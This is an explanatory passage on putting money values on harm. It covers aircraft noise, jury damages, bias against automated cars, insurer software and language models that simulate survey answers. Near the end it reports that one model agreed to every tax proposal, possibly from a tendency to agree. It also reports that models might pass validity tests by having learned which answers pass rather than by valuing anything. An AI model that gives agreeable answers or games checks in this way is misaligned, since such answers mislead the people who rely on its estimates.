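British governments also put a monetary value on noise, as in the Department for Transport's *Heathrow Expansion Appraisal Report* (2026). NEF, a think tank critical of airport expansion, revealed in *Aircraft noise more damaging to wellbeing than previously thought* (2026) that the department had commissioned a wellbeing valuation of aircraft noise and never published it. The consultancy Simetrica Jacobs had completed the study in 2021.

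For daytime noise of around 56 decibels, official guidance values one extra decibel at £75 per household per year, while the unpublished study put it at £900 or more. For night noise of around 49 decibels, the values were £110 in the guidance and £3,100 in the study. Using the higher values, NEF estimated that fully compensating residents around Heathrow would cost £1.6 billion a year.

The government told NEF that it hadn't published the study because the pandemic had forced it to reprioritise its work, and that two newer surveys would provide more robust evidence. These were the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation Noise Attitudes Survey 2023-2024* (2026) and the *Aviation Night Noise Effects (ANNE) study* (2026). Their first results cover annoyance and sleep, but the Civil Aviation Authority left wellbeing for later analysis, so they don't show whether £75 or £900 is closer to the truth.

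Large sums from a wellbeing valuation need checking because the method divides the effect of noise by the effect of income. If extra income raised satisfaction only half as much as the Schiphol model estimates, the €34 a month would become €68, with no change in the noise or in anyone's reaction to it.

The method also assumes that one person's 7 on the ladder means the same as another's. Van Praag and Baarsma accept that nobody can prove or refute this. They point out that survey designers routinely assume it, but that doesn't show it is true. Even the same person's answers may not be comparable over time. After twenty years under a flight path, someone may have lowered their idea of the best possible life, and may now give a 7 to a life they would once have given a 5.

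### Decision utility and experienced utility

The prices differ partly because house prices and survey bids reflect what people choose (decision utility), which may not match what they later feel (experienced utility). Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. The patient forgets the shock each time, so they have no preference between the toasters. Someone who looked only at the patient's choices would conclude the toasters were equally good.

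Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility. They thought that nobody could measure it, and that choices already reveal it because rational people choose what will make them feel best. Against the first, Kahneman and colleagues cite evidence that people rate feelings in similar ways. For example, patients' overall ratings of a colonoscopy correlated at 0.67 with their doctors' ratings of how much it had hurt. Against the second, they describe experiments in which people chose to repeat the longer of two painful experiences because it had a milder ending, as the peak-end rule predicts.

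They propose to measure a whole experience by adding up how it feels at each moment:

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

Here $u(t)$ is the feeling at time $t$, with zero for neutral, and $v$ converts the ratings to a scale on which it makes sense to add them. Kahneman and colleagues derive this formula from three assumptions: a neutral period adds nothing to the total, improving a moment never makes the total worse, and replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better.

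Suppose a new flight path opens over two families, and both rate the noise at −6 for the first year. One family gets used to it and rates the next nine years at −1, while the other stays at −6. If the ratings need no conversion, the ten-year totals are −15 and −60. A survey in the first year would show no difference between the families, and a survey in the tenth year would miss the first family's bad year.

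The ladder doesn't measure these feelings directly, since people use it to rate their life as a whole. Kahneman and Sugden consider an alternative, the day reconstruction method, in which people go through the previous day episode by episode and report how they felt during each. This might pick up a plane that woke someone at five in the morning, which the person could easily overlook when choosing a step on the ladder.

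### Getting used to harm

The difference between the two kinds of utility matters more because people often predict their feelings badly, even about small things. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, participants couldn't predict how a week of repeated consumption would change their taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music.

The best-known example of misprediction concerns disability. In 1978, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 lottery winners and a comparison group of 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, average ratings of present happiness were 2.96 for the paralysed people, 3.82 for the comparison group and 4.00 for the lottery winners. Most people expect larger differences. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge years of living with paralysis by imagining the tragedy of becoming paralysed.

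That study was small and measured people only once, and the paralysed group was still clearly less happy than the comparison group. Later researchers used surveys that had followed the same people since before they became disabled. Lucas (2007) found lasting falls in life satisfaction after people became disabled, with little recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) estimated that people recovered roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the initial fall, depending on how severe the disability was. People do seem to adapt to disability, but usually only partly, and estimates of how much they adapt vary considerably.

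The evidence that people get used to aircraft noise is weaker. *Effects of Changes in Acoustic and Non-Acoustic Factors on Public Health* reports a series of surveys around Hanoi's airport. Annoyance rose in the second and third surveys even where noise had fallen, but the fourth and fifth showed no such significant increase. The researchers suggest that better sound insulation and a smaller share of recent arrivals may have helped. Length of residence did affect annoyance in Hanoi, but the improvement may be due as much to better insulation as to people getting used to the noise. Earlier work by Fields found that people did not simply adapt the longer they lived in a place.

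The British results give little reason to expect that residents will stop minding the noise. The Civil Aviation Authority collected 45,486 responses around ten airports and counted people as highly annoyed if they rated their annoyance at 8 or more out of 10. Ten per cent were highly annoyed at about 43 decibels, averaged over 16 hours of a summer day, compared with 54 decibels in the 2014 survey. Annoyance was higher at every noise level, even in areas that both surveys covered. The authority says it can't attribute the change to specific causes, because both society and the survey methods had changed. The two surveys didn't follow the same individuals, so they can't show whether anyone had adapted. AEF (2026), a campaign group, reports that 10 per cent of people in the ANNE study were highly annoyed by night noise at 43 decibels, and 10 per cent reported highly disturbed sleep at 44.

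### What someone who has adapted is owed

Suppose a council can afford to soundproof only one of two equally noisy districts. People in the first barely notice the planes any more, while people in the second still lie awake. The noise causes more distress in the second district, so it's hard to see why the council should choose the first. A survey asking residents to put a money value on the noise might mislead the council because of the forecasting errors that Kahneman and Sugden describe, especially during a public row over a new runway.

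But annoyance can fade while the loss remains. A family may stop minding the planes because it no longer eats in the garden and always sleeps with the windows shut. Amartya Sen similarly argued in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that people who live with lasting deprivation may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so that a measure of satisfaction hides how badly off they are. Disability is a clearer case. A wheelchair user who is as happy as everyone else still has a claim to a ramp at the town hall, because the claim rests on needing to get into the building.

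Counting only the distress residents feel also leaves out harm they don't notice. NEF notes that acute noise exposure is associated with higher rates of cardiovascular disease and stroke, and a resident who has stopped hearing the planes may still be at risk. So if someone has adapted, an airport may owe them less for continuing distress, but no less for the years before they adapted, the garden they can't use or the risk to their health.

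Suppose residents dread a new runway for three years and then hardly notice the planes. Dread is unpleasant, so those three years count as part of what they experienced, but the dread shouldn't be treated as evidence of how bad the noise will be. Instead of moving the planes, the airport might do better to play residents recordings from under a similar flight path, or put them in touch with people who live there. A routing system that gave full weight to dread would also create an incentive to frighten residents.

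Some people would still object to the runway after learning how they would probably feel. They may not want to become someone who no longer notices birdsong. This wish counts under informed choice but not under felt cost. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that people always know what is good for them, but they don't conclude that governments should override people's choices. They think the better case for leaving people alone is that freedom is valuable and that those with coercive power may abuse it.

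Informed choice works better for decisions a resident can make alone, such as whether to take insulation or cash, than for collective ones, such as where the planes go. If a government chose flight paths by residents' willingness to pay, rich districts would have more influence than poor ones.

### A program that minimises annoyance

A flight-routing program could use the British survey to choose the route with the fewest highly annoyed people:

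$$A(r) = \sum_i n_i\, p(L_i(r))$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people in area $i$, $L_i(r)$ is the noise there if planes take route $r$, and $p(L)$ is the share of people who are highly annoyed at noise level $L$. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, that share is 7.9 per cent at 40 decibels, 19.5 per cent at 50 and 40.6 per cent at 60. The table applies these figures to an invented town of 10,000 people and a village of 3,000.

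| Route | Highly annoyed in the town | Highly annoyed in the village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the town | 1,950 (at 50 dB) | 237 (at 40 dB) | 2,187 |
| Over the village | 790 (at 40 dB) | 1,218 (at 60 dB) | 2,008 |

The program routes the planes over the village. This reduces the total by 179 but makes about five times as many villagers highly annoyed as before. The formula does not account for their objection that they now bear most of the noise.

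Predicted annoyance decides the route, so the program passes the use test. It does less well at tracking, because the curve describes average responses to noise that people already live with. The Hanoi surveys suggest that annoyance can rise when conditions change, even in places that get quieter. Annoyance also varies between individuals, and *Exploring the Relationship between Noise Sensitivity, Annoyance and Health-Related Quality of Life* reports a wide range among people living with equivalent levels of noise in one small area.

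The noise predictions can also be wrong. Since 1 October 2026, planes on one approach to Brussels Airport have had to start their descent higher and farther out. Brussels Environment found that this made virtually no difference in noise for residents, according to The Brussels Times' *New flight path measures fail to reduce aircraft noise over Brussels*. Around Schiphol, by contrast, air traffic was on average 2.09 decibels quieter in 2025 than in 2018, according to NL Times' *Quieter planes are actually reducing noise around Schiphol Airport, measurements show* (2026). The British curve would predict less annoyance there, but only a new survey of residents could confirm it. To pass the error test, a routing program would need such surveys after every major change, and they would have to include people who never complain.

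The program fails the content test because an annoyance score combines different responses. Schreckenberg, Meis and colleagues (2010), in *Aircraft Noise and Quality of Life around Frankfurt Airport*, surveyed 2,312 residents and found that their reactions depended on their attitudes to the source of the noise as well as on the sound level. Annoyance can also include fear of a crash, or anger at people who could reduce the noise and don't. Suppose an airport promised a village no flights before six in the morning, then scheduled some at five. Some villagers may be highly annoyed because the planes wake them, and others because the airport broke its word. Quieter planes would help the first group but wouldn't address the second group's complaint. To keep the promise, the program would have to rule out flights before six regardless of the scores.

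Regular surveys would also create a problem if the program used them to update the annoyance it predicts for each district. Where people had adapted or given up hope, predicted annoyance would fall, and the program would send more planes over them. An airport could get the same result by persuading residents to expect no better. A limit on night noise at every home would protect those residents no matter how used to the planes they had become.

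## Turning outrage and pain into damages

Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and money is usually the only remedy they can offer. David Dao settled with United for an undisclosed sum. At a trial, a jury might have had to decide how much money to award for his injuries, and then whether anyone should pay extra for how they had treated him.

US law treats these questions separately. Compensatory damages make up for the injured person's losses, including medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and deter others. An award for pain should reflect how much the person suffered, while a punitive award is closer to a moral response because jurors base it largely on how badly they think the defendant behaved.

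The amounts juries award can be hard to explain. In one case discussed in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), BMW sold a man a repainted car as new. An Alabama jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. A state court halved the punitive award, and in 1996 the US Supreme Court rejected the remaining $2 million as "grossly excessive".

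### Shared outrage and erratic awards

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, reported an experiment that helps explain such sums. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each of them ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. Everyone was to assume that the customer had already received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how much punishment it deserved, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages in dollars. The size of the company and the severity of the injury varied, which made 28 versions of the cases.

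When rating punishment, men and women, black, white and Hispanic people, and people of different ages and incomes ranked the cases in almost the same order, with a median correlation of 0.99 between groups. But this compares group averages, which hide disagreement between individuals. Real juries are small, so the researchers also simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each version of a case and taking the median as the verdict. They then drew new juries for the same cases and compared the two sets of verdicts. The correlation was 0.89 for punishment ratings and 0.87 for outrage, but only 0.42 for dollar awards.

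In one version, a large company had seriously harmed a plaintiff called Joan. The simulated juries in her case gave similar punishment ratings, but 95 per cent of their awards ranged from $500,000 to $15 million. Such a company could predict fairly well how angry a jury would be but have little idea how large the award would be.

Making the company larger also nearly doubled the average award, from $526,398 to $1,009,994, but had no significant effect on either kind of rating. This makes sense if people want the punishment to hurt, since a small fine barely affects a large company.

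All of the cases concerned product liability. Sunstein and his co-authors say that people might agree less about sexual harassment or racial discrimination.

### Two jurors without a reference value

People can agree about severity and still name very different sums, because a dollar scale has no top and nobody has told them what any point on it means. Psychologists who ask people to judge the loudness of sounds often begin by playing one sound and telling everyone to call it 5, a reference value known as a modulus. Without a modulus, each listener picks their own starting point, so listeners who agree that one sound is twice as loud as another can still give enormously different numbers.

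A simple model of punitive damages works in the same way. Suppose that juror $i$ awards

$$A_{ij} = m_i\, s_j$$

in case $j$, where $s_j$ is how severe the wrong seems and $m_i$ is the number of dollars that the juror attaches to one unit of severity. The two invented jurors below see exactly the same severity in two cases.

| Case | Severity | First juror ($50,000 a unit) | Second juror ($1 million a unit) |
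|---|---|---|---|
| Careless warning label | 2 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Concealed defect | 5 | $250,000 | $5 million |

Both jurors think the concealed defect deserves two and a half times as much in damages as the careless label. But a juror normally hears only one of the cases. If the first juror hears the defect case and the second hears the label case, the careless company pays eight times as much as the one that hid a danger. If a judge had told both jurors that damages for a wrong like the careless label are usually $200,000, they would probably have agreed on about $500,000 for the defect.

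Some evidence suggests that reference values help. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others on awards for pain and suffering. Telling people the average award for an injury, the range that covered most awards, or the amounts in four similar cases greatly reduced the variation in their awards.

The first juror isn't buying anything, so the $100,000 isn't a price in the usual sense. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that dollar answers from jurors, and from people in surveys about public goods, are better understood as expressions of attitudes than as economic preferences. On that view, if one jury awards $2 million and another awards $100,000, an analyst can't conclude that the first jury was twenty times as angry.

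### Converting ratings into dollars

Sunstein and colleagues suggest having juries rate how much punishment a defendant deserves, which they do well, and using a formula to convert the rating into dollars. They fitted such a formula to their own data and measured how much each method's awards differed from the median award of everyone who had judged the case, which they treated as the community's view. In the median case, juries that named dollar amounts had more than twice the error of juries that gave ratings. In Joan's case against a medium-sized company, the typical error was about $913,000 with dollar amounts and $402,000 with ratings.

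The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same cases. But averaging probably explains much of the gain, and its benefit should carry over to new cases. When the researchers increased the simulated juries from 12 people to 30, the correlation for dollar awards rose from 0.42 to 0.80, because jurors with extreme private scales have less influence on the median of a larger group.

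Somebody still has to choose the formula for converting outrage into dollars, because even a very precise rating of outrage doesn't determine how many dollars a point is worth. They could base the formula on what the public would award or on experts' judgment of what a given sum would do to the defendant. The choice resembles setting the weight on discomfort in the taxi's cost function.

A jury's rating also has an advantage over the anger scores in earlier cases, because by the time jurors answer, the lawsuit has identified the defendant, the act and the person who was hurt. The rating itself still records only intensity, but the trial supplies much of the information the content test requires. An insurer that stored the ratings without the case files would lose that information.

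### Deliberation and the purpose of punishment

Real jurors talk to each other before setting damages. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, a study of more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 people, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) found that discussion made dollar awards larger and less predictable. Awards apparently grew because arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. On the rating scale, discussion pushed high ratings up and low ratings down. A program that predicted a verdict by averaging jurors' views from before they talked would therefore tend to predict too little money in serious cases.

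Exxon helped pay for the 1998 experiment while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers say that Exxon bears no responsibility for their analysis. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), the legal scholar Neal Feigenson reviewed *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*, a 2002 book that collects these studies and others. He declined to hold industry funding against the work and accepted most of the experimental results, but he objected to how the book interprets them. He thought it made juries look worse than the data justify and included too little about real awards.

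Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues could predict the logarithms of real punitive awards fairly well from the facts of the cases. Sunstein and colleagues accept this but reply that defendants pay in dollars. A prediction of $1 million that could be off by a factor of five in either direction can look fairly accurate on a logarithmic scale, but it means the award could be anywhere from $200,000 to $5 million.

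Feigenson's other main objection is that the book judges juries by how well they deter harm and ignores retribution. The usual economic theory starts from the fact that some wrongdoers escape. If an act causes harm worth $H$ and the chance of having to pay for it is $p$, then the total damages should be

$$D = \frac{H}{p}$$

For a harm of $200,000 and a one-in-four chance of being held liable, total damages are $800,000, of which $600,000 is punitive. If the wrongdoer is certain to be held liable, the punitive part is zero, however outrageous the act was. Outrage doesn't indicate how likely a wrongdoer is to be held liable, so jurors who set damages by their outrage will look incompetent by this standard.

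If the purpose of an award is to express what a community thinks of the act, jurors should consult their outrage. This is a good objection to calling an award too high, but a weaker one to calling awards erratic, since someone who believes in retribution has no reason to want one company to pay thirty times as much as another for the same wrong. The 1997 article discusses retribution at some length, so the criticism applies better to the book than to the original experiment.

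Feigenson describes a result in which jurors were more likely to punish a company if they knew it had done a competent cost-benefit analysis before acting. In another experiment, 84 per cent of participants voted for punitive damages over an aeroplane defect, even though fixing it would have cost more than the expected accidents. A taxi driver who hurries also puts other people at risk to save time, but leaves no record of how much risk was accepted for the time saved. An automated taxi's cost function may contain that figure, which a lawyer can show to a jury.

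### Judges and self-driving taxis

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether judges respond differently to an accident when a machine is driving. At judicial conferences, mostly in the United States, they gave each of 967 judges one of two short cases about a taxi that hit a pedestrian. In both, sunlight reflecting off a mirrored building made the road appear clear, to a human driver in one case and to a self-driving car's sensors in the other. Both cases stated that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates. The same company owned both kinds of taxi, so judges could not have been responding to a difference in the owner's wealth.

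In the first case, 531 judges divided fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, they assigned 52 per cent of the fault to the taxi when it drove itself and 43 per cent when a person drove it. Under the rules that applied, a pedestrian who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. A judge whose figures matched these averages would therefore award $5,200 on a $10,000 claim against the self-driving taxi and nothing against the human-driven one. Sixty-seven per cent of judges assigned at least half the blame to the self-driving taxi, compared with 51 per cent for the human-driven one.

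The other 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering. The taxi company had accepted full liability, and the two sides had already settled the medical bills and lost wages. The pedestrian, a 31-year-old programmer, still had a stiff neck, bad headaches and numbness in one hand two years later. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human drove it.

The median award was $100,000 in both versions, so the difference came from the extremes. Nine judges awarded nothing to the man hit by the self-driving taxi, compared with 21 for the man hit by the human driver. Twenty-three judges awarded at least $1 million in the self-driving version and 15 in the human version, though that difference alone could easily be chance. An analysis of the whole distribution still found a significant effect. But more than a fifth of the judges named no figure, many because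 they felt they had too little information. The result for fault is more convincing than the result for damages.

Differences between groups of judges were larger than the effect of the driver. New York family court judges awarded $544,000 on average and Canadian judges $118,000. Local law and custom may account for some of that gap, but experience with damages doesn't lead all judges to use the same dollar scale.

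### Deaths caused by automated cars

The public also seems to give extra weight to harm by machines. Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020), in *Death by automation*, asked about 400 people in and around The Hague and Delft to choose between transport policies for 2045. Each policy listed a reduction in travel time and the number of deaths caused by conventional cars, by technical failures of automated cars, and by misuse of automated cars, such as hacking. The researchers inferred how bad people considered each kind of death from their choices, rather than asking them directly.

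Half of the participants saw the current Dutch figures first, which were about 600 deaths a year from conventional cars and none from automated ones. In this group, a death from a technical failure counted 54 per cent more than a death caused by a conventional car, and a death from misuse counted 122 per cent more. If two policies save the same amount of travel time, people with these weights will choose the one with the lower value of

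$$W = D_{\text{conventional}} + 1.54\,D_{\text{failure}} + 2.22\,D_{\text{misuse}}$$

The two policies below are invented, but all their figures come from the ranges in the experiment.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from conventional cars | 300 | 400 |
| Deaths from technical failures | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths from misuse | 30 | 0 |
| **All deaths** | **430** | **450** |
| **Weighted total** | **521** | **477** |

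People with these weights would choose policy B, although 20 more people die under it each year. A government that used the same weights in its planning would represent the public's response accurately, but more people would die as a result.

The other participants first saw an expert's forecast in which automated cars already caused some deaths and conventional cars caused fewer than today. They gave only 12 per cent extra weight to deaths from technical failures, which could be chance, and 71 per cent to deaths from misuse. Huang and colleagues conclude that deaths caused by automated cars get some of their extra weight because they are still so rare that each one stands out. The two groups differed significantly, but the researchers found a steady decline in weight as the forecast number rose only after leaving out people who said they had ignored the forecast. The sample was also small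 and unusually well educated, so the percentages may not hold in other countries.

### Bias or reason

Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased, but they allow that the judges might be right to hold automated cars to a higher standard. Separating fault from damages helps here.

There are decent reasons for assigning more fault to the self-driving taxi. A human driver dazzled by a sudden flash has a second or less to react, but engineers have years to think about mirrored buildings. The same software may also run in thousands of other taxis, which could all make the same mistake. The judges knew that the accident rates were similar, but that doesn't answer either point. A company with a good overall record can still have neglected an obvious test.

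None of this makes a stiff neck more painful. The judges setting damages considered the same injury whether or not a human was driving, and the company had already accepted liability. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some may have assumed a harder impact, because human drivers often brake at the last moment. Others may have wanted to punish the company and had no way to do so except through the award. That would be an understandable moral response, but it would make the award a poor measure of pain.

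Some of the extra blame is clearly bias. In a study that Rachlinski and Wistrich review, people held an automated car more responsible than a human-driven one even when a third party had caused the crash. The judges in their own study also assigned more fault to a human driver called Bonnie (47 per cent) than to an otherwise identical one called Brad (39 per cent). The gap in average fault wasn't statistically significant, but significantly more judges gave Bonnie at least half the blame.

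We can tell a reason from a bias by changing the facts that the reason depends on. If people blame a company for what its engineers could have foreseen, they should blame it less if it had tested its sensors against hundreds of mirrored buildings, and more if it had ignored a warning. Another study that Rachlinski and Wistrich cite hints that blame does respond in this way, since people blamed the human driver more than the automated car when a driver could have anticipated the danger. The Dutch results suggest that rarity matters too. Forecasting more deaths from automated cars doesn't make any one of them more excusable, so the part of the extra weight that disappeared probably didn't rest on a judgement about carelessness.

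People also care about what a car does after it has hit someone. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite an online survey in which an automated car had to risk hitting either five road workers or one. The expected number of deaths was the same, and any collision would be fatal whatever the car did next. Forty-eight per cent of participants wanted the car to steer towards the single worker when it would detect a collision with the five, but would fail to detect one with the single worker and drive on. The share was 72 per cent when the car would detect a collision with the single worker but not with the five. More than nine in ten thought an automated car should stop, call the police and record the accident.

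Driving away from a person you have killed is a further wrong, and the law punishes human drivers for it. A planner that counts only injuries would treat the preference for stopping as irrational, because stopping saved nobody in these scenarios. Jackie Fielder made a similar complaint about the robotaxi that killed KitKat when she said a human driver can get out and apologise. Most participants probably wanted somebody to answer for the death, which requires the car at least to detect that it has hit someone.

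### Colossus

Most injury claims never reach a judge or jury, because an insurer settles them first. Since the 1990s, some US insurers have used a program called Colossus to help set their offers. The insurer's claims adjuster enters the person's injuries, treatment and lasting effects. Colossus assigns severity points to these and converts the total into a suggested payment range. The insurer controls the conversion by "tuning" the program with a sample of claims it has already settled.

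Suppose the programmer with the stiff neck gets 40 points for his neck, 25 for his headaches and 15 for his numb hand. (The real point values are different.) If the insurer has set the program to $150 a point in his region, it suggests $12,000. In a region set to $100 a point, it suggests $8,000 for the same injuries.

Regulators had a similar concern about Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers. State insurance departments examined how the company used Colossus and found that it did not tune the program consistently across its regions. In a settlement announced in October 2010, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to the states, adopt a uniform method for selecting the claims used in tuning, strengthen its oversight and tell claimants that it might use the program.

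Colossus scores severity first and then converts the score into dollars, much as Sunstein and colleagues recommend for juries. But with Colossus, the company that has to pay also sets the conversion. Using one setting everywhere makes the offers consistent, but they could all be low.

The program passes the use test whenever adjusters follow its suggestions. It tracks pain only as well as the medical records do, so a claimant who never told a doctor about the headaches may get no points for them. Claimants can correct a bad offer by rejecting it and going to court. This is a form of error test, but it is slow and expensive, and someone who doesn't know that a program was involved can't ask what the adjuster entered. The points also leave out what the injured person blames the driver for, because they describe only the injury.

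### A model trained on past awards

A developer could skip the points and train a model on past cases to predict the award directly from the facts. (A developer could also ask a language model for a sum.) The trained model would average over many jurors' private scales, so two people with the same injury would get the same figure, which is an improvement on the two jurors in the table.

What it learns beyond that depends partly on a technical choice. Suppose that similar cases ended in awards $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_n$ and the model has to predict a single figure $a$. The two usual ways of training it are

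$$\min_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} (A_i - a)^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} |A_i - a|$$

A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the mean award, while one trained to minimize absolute error predicts the median. Trained on the awards that Rachlinski and Wistrich collected, the first model would predict $74,000 more for an injury caused by a self-driving taxi than for one caused by a human driver ($330,000 against $256,000). The second would predict $100,000 for both, because the medians were the same. An engineer who chose between the two formulas for statistical reasons alone would also be deciding whether the judges' response to machines affects what people receive.

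The model would also learn whatever else affects awards. Sunstein and colleagues note that larger demands from plaintiffs tend to produce larger awards, so the model could give more to people whose lawyers ask for more. If it predicted fault as well, it could learn to assign more fault to Bonnie than to Brad. Deleting the drivers' names might fix that, but it wouldn't separate the fair part of the extra blame for self-driving taxis from the unfair part, because the same percentage includes both.

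Settlements are worse training data than verdicts in one respect. People who are short of money often accept a low offer because they can't wait for a trial, like the nurse with overdue rent who gives up an airline seat for $700. A model trained on settlements could learn that such people need less compensation. Its predictions could also influence the settlements it is later trained on. If an insurer offers 10 per cent less than the model predicts, everyone accepts, and the insurer retrains the model on the results, then after five rounds the model will value a $50,000 injury at about $29,500. The injury will be just as painful, and every settlement will have been within 10 per cent of the model's prediction.

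Checking the predictions against later settlements would therefore not reveal the problem. The insurer would have to ask claimants, including those who accepted the first offer, how they were doing a year or two after the settlement, and compare their answers with what it paid them.

Judges can also give reasons. Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend that judges who treat automated cars differently explain why in a written opinion, which would either justify the difference or expose it as prejudice. In their own earlier research, writing explanations did not make judges rely less on misleading intuitions. But a company can appeal if the reason is bad, and if it is good, engineers can act on it by testing their sensors against mirrored glass. A model trained only on damages amounts produces a figure for the company to pay without showing its engineers what to fix.

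## Language models that answer for the public

A model trained on past awards learns from decisions judges and juries made about real injuries. A language model can give a figure for almost any harm, including harms no court has considered, on behalf of people nobody has asked. A researcher describes a person to the model, or supplies that person's earlier answers, and asks how the person would vote, choose or feel. Companies already sell these simulated answers as a substitute for surveys.

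Checking the simulated answers against real ones requires asking people, which the simulation was supposed to avoid. Economists have long had a similar problem with surveys about things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers, because there is no market price to check the answers against. They instead check whether the answers make sense together.

### A water survey put to six models

In 2023, Vossler and colleagues published a survey of households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. People voted on policies that would improve water quality in return for an annual tax over five years. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, presented the same policies to six language models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Each model had to advise a family of four whether to vote yes or no.

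Alexander and Kling tested nine policies, covering three kinds of improvement in each of three places: the family's own watershed, another of the same size elsewhere, and the whole study region, which is about 25 times larger. They used ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year, and household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They asked every question ten times, which produced 2,700 votes per model and 16,200 in total.

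One way they estimated willingness to pay was to fit a curve to the votes:

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the annual tax, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers chosen to fit the votes. At $t = \alpha/\beta$ the chance of a yes vote is one half, so $\alpha/\beta$ is the estimated value of the policy. If the votes barely respond to the tax, $\beta$ is close to zero and the method gives no usable value.

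The most basic validity test is whether yes votes become rarer as the tax rises. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when a family on $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that price. As theory predicts, yes votes from the two newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, fell to 0 and 8 per cent respectively.

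Haiku's result may partly reflect a tendency to agree, since Alexander and Kling didn't vary the order of the two options. When they asked for the most that a family on $100,000 should pay, Haiku's median answer ranged from $575 to $1,650 depending on the form of the question. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure. Dollar figures from a model can therefore be as unstable as those from jurors.

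A larger good should also be worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains. One policy delivered everything that another did and more, and the models valued it less only once, by a margin that could be chance. The comparison between the family's own watershed and the whole region, which includes it, was more demanding. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the watershed in five of eight cases.

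Finally, willingness to pay should rise with income, and it never fell in 69 comparisons. However, many of the values for the richest household were above $3,000, the highest tax offered, so the test was unlikely to catch a mistake there.

### Coherent answers can still be wrong

The table compares the two newest models with the people in the original survey. It gives the estimated value, in dollars a year, of a one-level improvement in water quality. The models were advising a family with an income of $75,000.

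| Area improved | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed | 316 | 1,155 | 1,623 |
| Another watershed | 165 | 462 | 925 |
| Whole region | 300 | 1,463 | 2,066 |

Across all nine policies, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. The comparison is approximate, partly because people's own watersheds vary in size, but that variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

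The validity tests can't detect the gaps because they only compare a model's answers with each other. If a set of values passes, the same values multiplied by four also pass, since their order doesn't change. But the size of the values matters to a government. If cleaning up the local watershed costs each household $800 a year, it isn't worth doing at the human average of $316 but is at Sonnet 5's $1,155.

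The table also shows that people's priorities differed from those in the models' answers. People valued the whole region about as much as their own watershed, which is coherent if they mainly want clean water near home. Both models' answers put a higher value on the region than on the watershed. Both patterns pass the test, so the test does not detect this difference.

Alexander and Kling add that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income that shrinks with distance. It might also have learned from economics papers which answers pass the tests.

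The models were advising a family rather than answering as one, so a higher figure isn't necessarily an error. Families may undervalue rivers, but the models' coherence doesn't show that they do.

Economists would ideally compare stated values with real payments. A passenger who names too low a price in Simon's seat auction may have to give up the seat for less than it is worth to them. A family that votes for a $1,155 tax may have to postpone repairing its car. Most survey respondents don't pay on the spot, but they may have to pay later if officials act on the results, and economists worry that respondents may not believe this. A language model can mention the car repair in its reasoning, but it has no car or budget and loses nothing if it exaggerates.

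Researchers could at least test whether a model acts on its stated values by giving it a household budget to manage and checking whether it still spends $1,155 on the river when that leaves less for everything else. This would be a better test of consistency, although the household, not the model, would still bear the expense.

### Choosing hotel rooms and boilers

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, studied models that spend someone else's money. They told each model that a traveller relied on it for all decisions, then gave it 240 pairs of hotel rooms to choose between. The rooms differed in price and six other features. From the choices, the researchers estimated how strongly each feature and the price affected the model's decision. In simplified form, the willingness to pay for feature $k$ is

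$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

If a harbour view raises a room's score by 0.3 and each extra HK$100 lowers it by 0.1, the view is worth HK$300. The table gives the results in Hong Kong dollars, beside values from a 2015 study of people choosing rooms at a Hong Kong hotel.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
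| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
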